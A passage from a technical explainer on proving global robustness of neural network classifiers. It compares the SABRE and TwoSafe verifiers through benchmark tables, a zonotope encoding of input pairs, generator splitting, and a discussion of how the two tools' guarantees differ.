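Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, using the score-based definition for one output at a time. They ran RaVeN first and applied branch and bound only where RaVeN failed. For comparison, they tried choosing at random which signs to split, and two methods that split on a unit's on/off state in a single run. One chooses units based on single runs, and the other uses SABRE's two-run estimate. The table shows how many problems each method solved beyond those RaVeN solved, and the last row gives totals that include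 RaVeN's.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN alone | SABRE | Random signs | On/off, single-run estimate | On/off, two-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | +67 | +44 | +12 | +9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +54 | +44 | +23 | +27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +27 | +11 | +6 | +8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | +23 | +8 | +28 | +31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | +33 | +9 | +24 | +23 |
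| Total solved | 817 | 115 | 319 | 231 | 208 | 213 |

SABRE solved the most problems overall but left 498 unsolved, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. Random sign splits solved more problems in total than either on/off method, and SABRE's way of choosing the signs solved another 88.

On CIFAR-10, the on/off methods beat SABRE because of the problems with the smallest distance between inputs. At ε = 1/256, each on/off method added 16 problems and SABRE added 5. At 3/256, the on/off methods added 4 each and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that a sign split gains little when the differences are already small. They also found more units with an undecided state in the CIFAR-10 network than in the similar MNIST and traffic-sign networks, so each split settles a smaller part of the problem.

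Another test varied how many input entries could differ between the two runs. When an eighth of the entries could differ, each of the three methods solved between 39 and 41 of the 45 problems. When every entry could differ, SABRE solved 24 and the on/off methods solved 15 and 17. The average number of undecided units, out of 2,068, rose from 17 to 406.

SABRE can fail to prove a true statement even with unlimited time, because knowing the sign of every difference doesn't make the network linear. In the line example at ε = 1.5, suppose d is positive. The first unit's output can then rise by up to 1.5 and the second's can fall by up to 1.5, so the bound remains 3. SABRE could never prove that η = 2 is enough, even though η = 1.5 is enough. Splitting on the units' on/off states in both runs would eventually give the exact value. Fukuda and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of split to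 future work.

### Writing a pair of inputs as a zonotope

TwoSafe, the 2026 verifier by Athavale and colleagues, also tracks differences, but it proves the definitions based on confidence. It represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points

c + t₁g₁ + … + tₙgₙ

where c is its centre, the vectors g₁, …, gₙ are its generators, and each tᵢ can be any number from −1 to 1. With two generators in a plane, this is normally a parallelogram. The advantage over separate ranges is that different units can share the same tᵢ, which records how their values depend on each other.

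For the two-input network from the beginning, with z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and output z₁ + z₂, we can write the inputs as x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5t₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5t₂. Sums are exact:

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5t₁ + 0.5t₂, x₁ − x₂ = 0.5t₁ − 0.5t₂

The first sum is never negative, so it passes through its ReLU unchanged. The second, v, lies between −1 and 1. On this range, ReLU(v) lies between 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5, so we can write it as 0.5v + 0.25 + 0.25t₃, with a new generator for the error. The output is then

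1.25 + 0.75t₁ + 0.25t₂ + 0.25t₃

This ranges from 0 to 2.5, while the true output ranges from 0 to 2. (Athavale and colleagues use an error term twice this size and get 0 to 3.)

If the network runs twice on the same input, each run still needs its own error term, so subtracting the two zonotopes leaves 0.25t₃ − 0.25t₄. This allows a difference of 0.5 between outputs that are identical. VeryDiff, a 2025 tool by Samuel Teuber and colleagues, avoids the problem with a third zonotope that tracks the difference through each layer. If the difference starts at 0 and both runs use the same weights, it stays at 0.

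VeryDiff compares two networks on one input, so it can always start from a difference of 0. TwoSafe compares one network on two inputs, and its three zonotopes have to describe exactly the pairs that are at most ε apart. Athavale and colleagues show that simple ways of doing this fail. For one input entry between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, they are as follows:

| First input x | Second input x′ | Difference x − x′ | Problem |
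|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5t₁ | 0.5 + 0.5t₁ | 0.1t₂ | x and x′ are always equal |
| 0.5 + 0.5t₁ | 0.5 + 0.5t₂ | 0.5t₁ − 0.5t₂ | the difference can reach 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5t₁ | 0.5 + 0.5t₁ + 0.1t₂ | −0.1t₂ | x′ can leave the domain |

The encoding in the top row omits pairs such as 0 and 0.1, so a proof based on it would be invalid. The middle encoding is valid, but the range it allows for the difference is ten times too wide. Giving the difference a separate generator, 0.1t₃, fixes the width, but the difference is then no longer tied to x and x′, which makes later bounds looser. The bottom encoding lets x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the tool could report a violation at an input outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Reducing the coefficient of t₁ to 0.4 keeps x′ within that range, but then x can only range from 0.1 to 0.9.

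The encoding that works moves both inputs away from a shared point. For an entry with centre c and half-width r, it is

x = c + (r − ε/2)t₁ + (ε/2)t₂

x′ = c + (r − ε/2)t₁ + (ε/2)t₃

x − x′ = (ε/2)t₂ − (ε/2)t₃

In the example, the shared point is 0.5 + 0.45t₁, which lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input is within 0.05 of it. Both inputs therefore stay between 0 and 1 and at most 0.1 apart. The encoding also covers every such pair. The shared point can be the midpoint of x and x′ or, if the midpoint is within 0.05 of an end of the domain, the nearer of 0.05 and 0.95. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope, and they checked the proof that it is exact with Isabelle, a proof-checking program.

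After following the three zonotopes through the network, TwoSafe uses a linear solver to check, for each pair of different classes, whether one could win in the first run and the other in the second. If a run must have confidence above τ, the winning score has to lead every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). This avoids the softmax approximation that limited the earlier verifier. With more than two classes, a run can meet this requirement without having confidence above τ, so the check can be stricter than necessary, but a proof is still valid. For the asymmetric definition, TwoSafe drops the required lead in the second run.

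### Cutting the problem without losing pairs

If the solver can't rule out a violation and TwoSafe finds no real one, the tool has to split the problem. Cutting the input region in two and checking each half separately would miss pairs on opposite sides of the cut. In the line example, a cut at 0 separates 0.5 and −0.5, which violate the symmetric definition at ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.6. Each half contains only one class, apart from the tie at 0, so both checks would pass.

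TwoSafe instead splits the range of a generator. If inputs range from −10 to 10, the shared point is 9.25t₁. Splitting t₁ at 0 gives one part where the shared point is at most 0 and another where it is at least 0. The inputs can still be up to 0.75 from the shared point, so they range from −10 to 0.75 in the first part and from −0.75 to 10 in the second. Both parts contain the pair 0.5 and −0.5, because 0 is a possible shared point for it. Every close pair has a shared point in at least one part, so the split loses no pairs. The overlap between the parts adds some repeated work, but TwoSafe can reduce the overlap by also splitting t₂ and t₃.

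### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks, each with a time limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The smallest has 4 inputs and 7 ReLU units, and predicts bar-exam results. A network that classifies particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has 16 inputs and 80 units. The ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 units in six layers, and the network that recognises human activities has 561 inputs and 500 units. The table shows how long TwoSafe took to prove each definition at ε = 0.001.

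| Network | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 0.6 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.6 and 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s |
| LHC | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| LHC | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activities | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| Activities | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 6.3 s |

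The activity network also passed at the thresholds in between, although the proof at 0.6 already covers them. At ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric definition only at τ = 0.99, in 2.5 seconds. It proved the symmetric definition at both 0.9 and 0.99.

Athavale and colleagues present the symmetric definition as a way to get guarantees where the asymmetric one cannot be proved. Their results support this in three cases: LHC at τ = 0.8, ACAS Xu at 0.6, and the activity network at 0.9 with the larger ε. In the other cases, proving the asymmetric property also proves the symmetric one, and was often faster. For LHC at τ = 0.9, the asymmetric proof took 0.7 seconds, while the symmetric proof took 38.

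The activity network has the most units and inputs, yet its proofs needed no splits, so the number of units doesn't explain the times. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on the size of its weights, which earlier work had found to make verification easier. The symmetric proofs for ACAS Xu needed 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. The ACAS Xu network is much deeper, so approximation errors can grow through more layers.

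The earlier verifier, which gives Marabou two copies of the network, proved only the bar-exam cases. On the activity network, it ran out of memory every time. On LHC, it reported violations from 0.6 to 0.9 and timed out at 0.99. On ACAS Xu, it timed out on all three asymmetric queries and on the symmetric one at 0.99, and reported violations for the other two symmetric queries. The paper marks all of these violations as spurious. LHC at 0.6 and 0.7 remains unsettled, because TwoSafe timed out there and a spurious counterexample doesn't rule out a real one.

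The ACAS Xu proofs also cover much less of the input range than the others. Athavale and colleagues describe the inputs as scaled to between −1 and 1, but they let two of the five vary by only 0.05 and another by only 0.08. The proofs for the other three networks cover the full normalised range. Since nobody has found a confident input in the smaller ACAS Xu domain, those guarantees may also be vacuous.

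### Comparing the tools

SABRE's networks have up to 9,518 units, compared with 500 for TwoSafe, but these sizes don't show which method scales better because the two prove different properties over different domains. SABRE limits the change in one score, while TwoSafe rules out changes of class among confident predictions. For image classifiers, SABRE's inputs must lie in a ball of radius 2/256 to 12/256 around a chosen image, with ε between 1/256 and 3/256. Both inputs can vary within the ball, so the property concerns pairs, but the proof doesn't cover images outside it. Both papers use ACAS Xu networks, but ε is 0.1 in one and 0.001 in the other.

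Score limits can sometimes give the kind of guarantee TwoSafe proves. If the bound of 0.578 for Wang, Huang and Zhu's 1,416-unit digit classifier held for all ten scores, the gap rule would protect every prediction with confidence above about 76%, and the network would satisfy the asymmetric definition at about τ = 0.76 and ε = 2/255. The paper gives bounds for only two of the ten scores, so this is not proven. For the largest digit classifier, a bound of 1.521 on every score would give a confidence threshold of about 95%. A TwoSafe proof doesn't limit the scores, because it allows them to change by any amount as long as no confident predictions conflict.

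A fair comparison would need shared test problems. As of June 2026, Athavale and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark for global robustness, so they chose networks from earlier papers. Fukuda and colleagues took networks from the verification competition and added their own domains and distances.

The query format by Roy and colleagues removes one obstacle. It can express a property over two runs of one network, and so identifies which units correspond. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in this format, and that the tools could handle most of them. Benchmark designers will still have to choose a definition, a domain, and values for ε and either η or τ.
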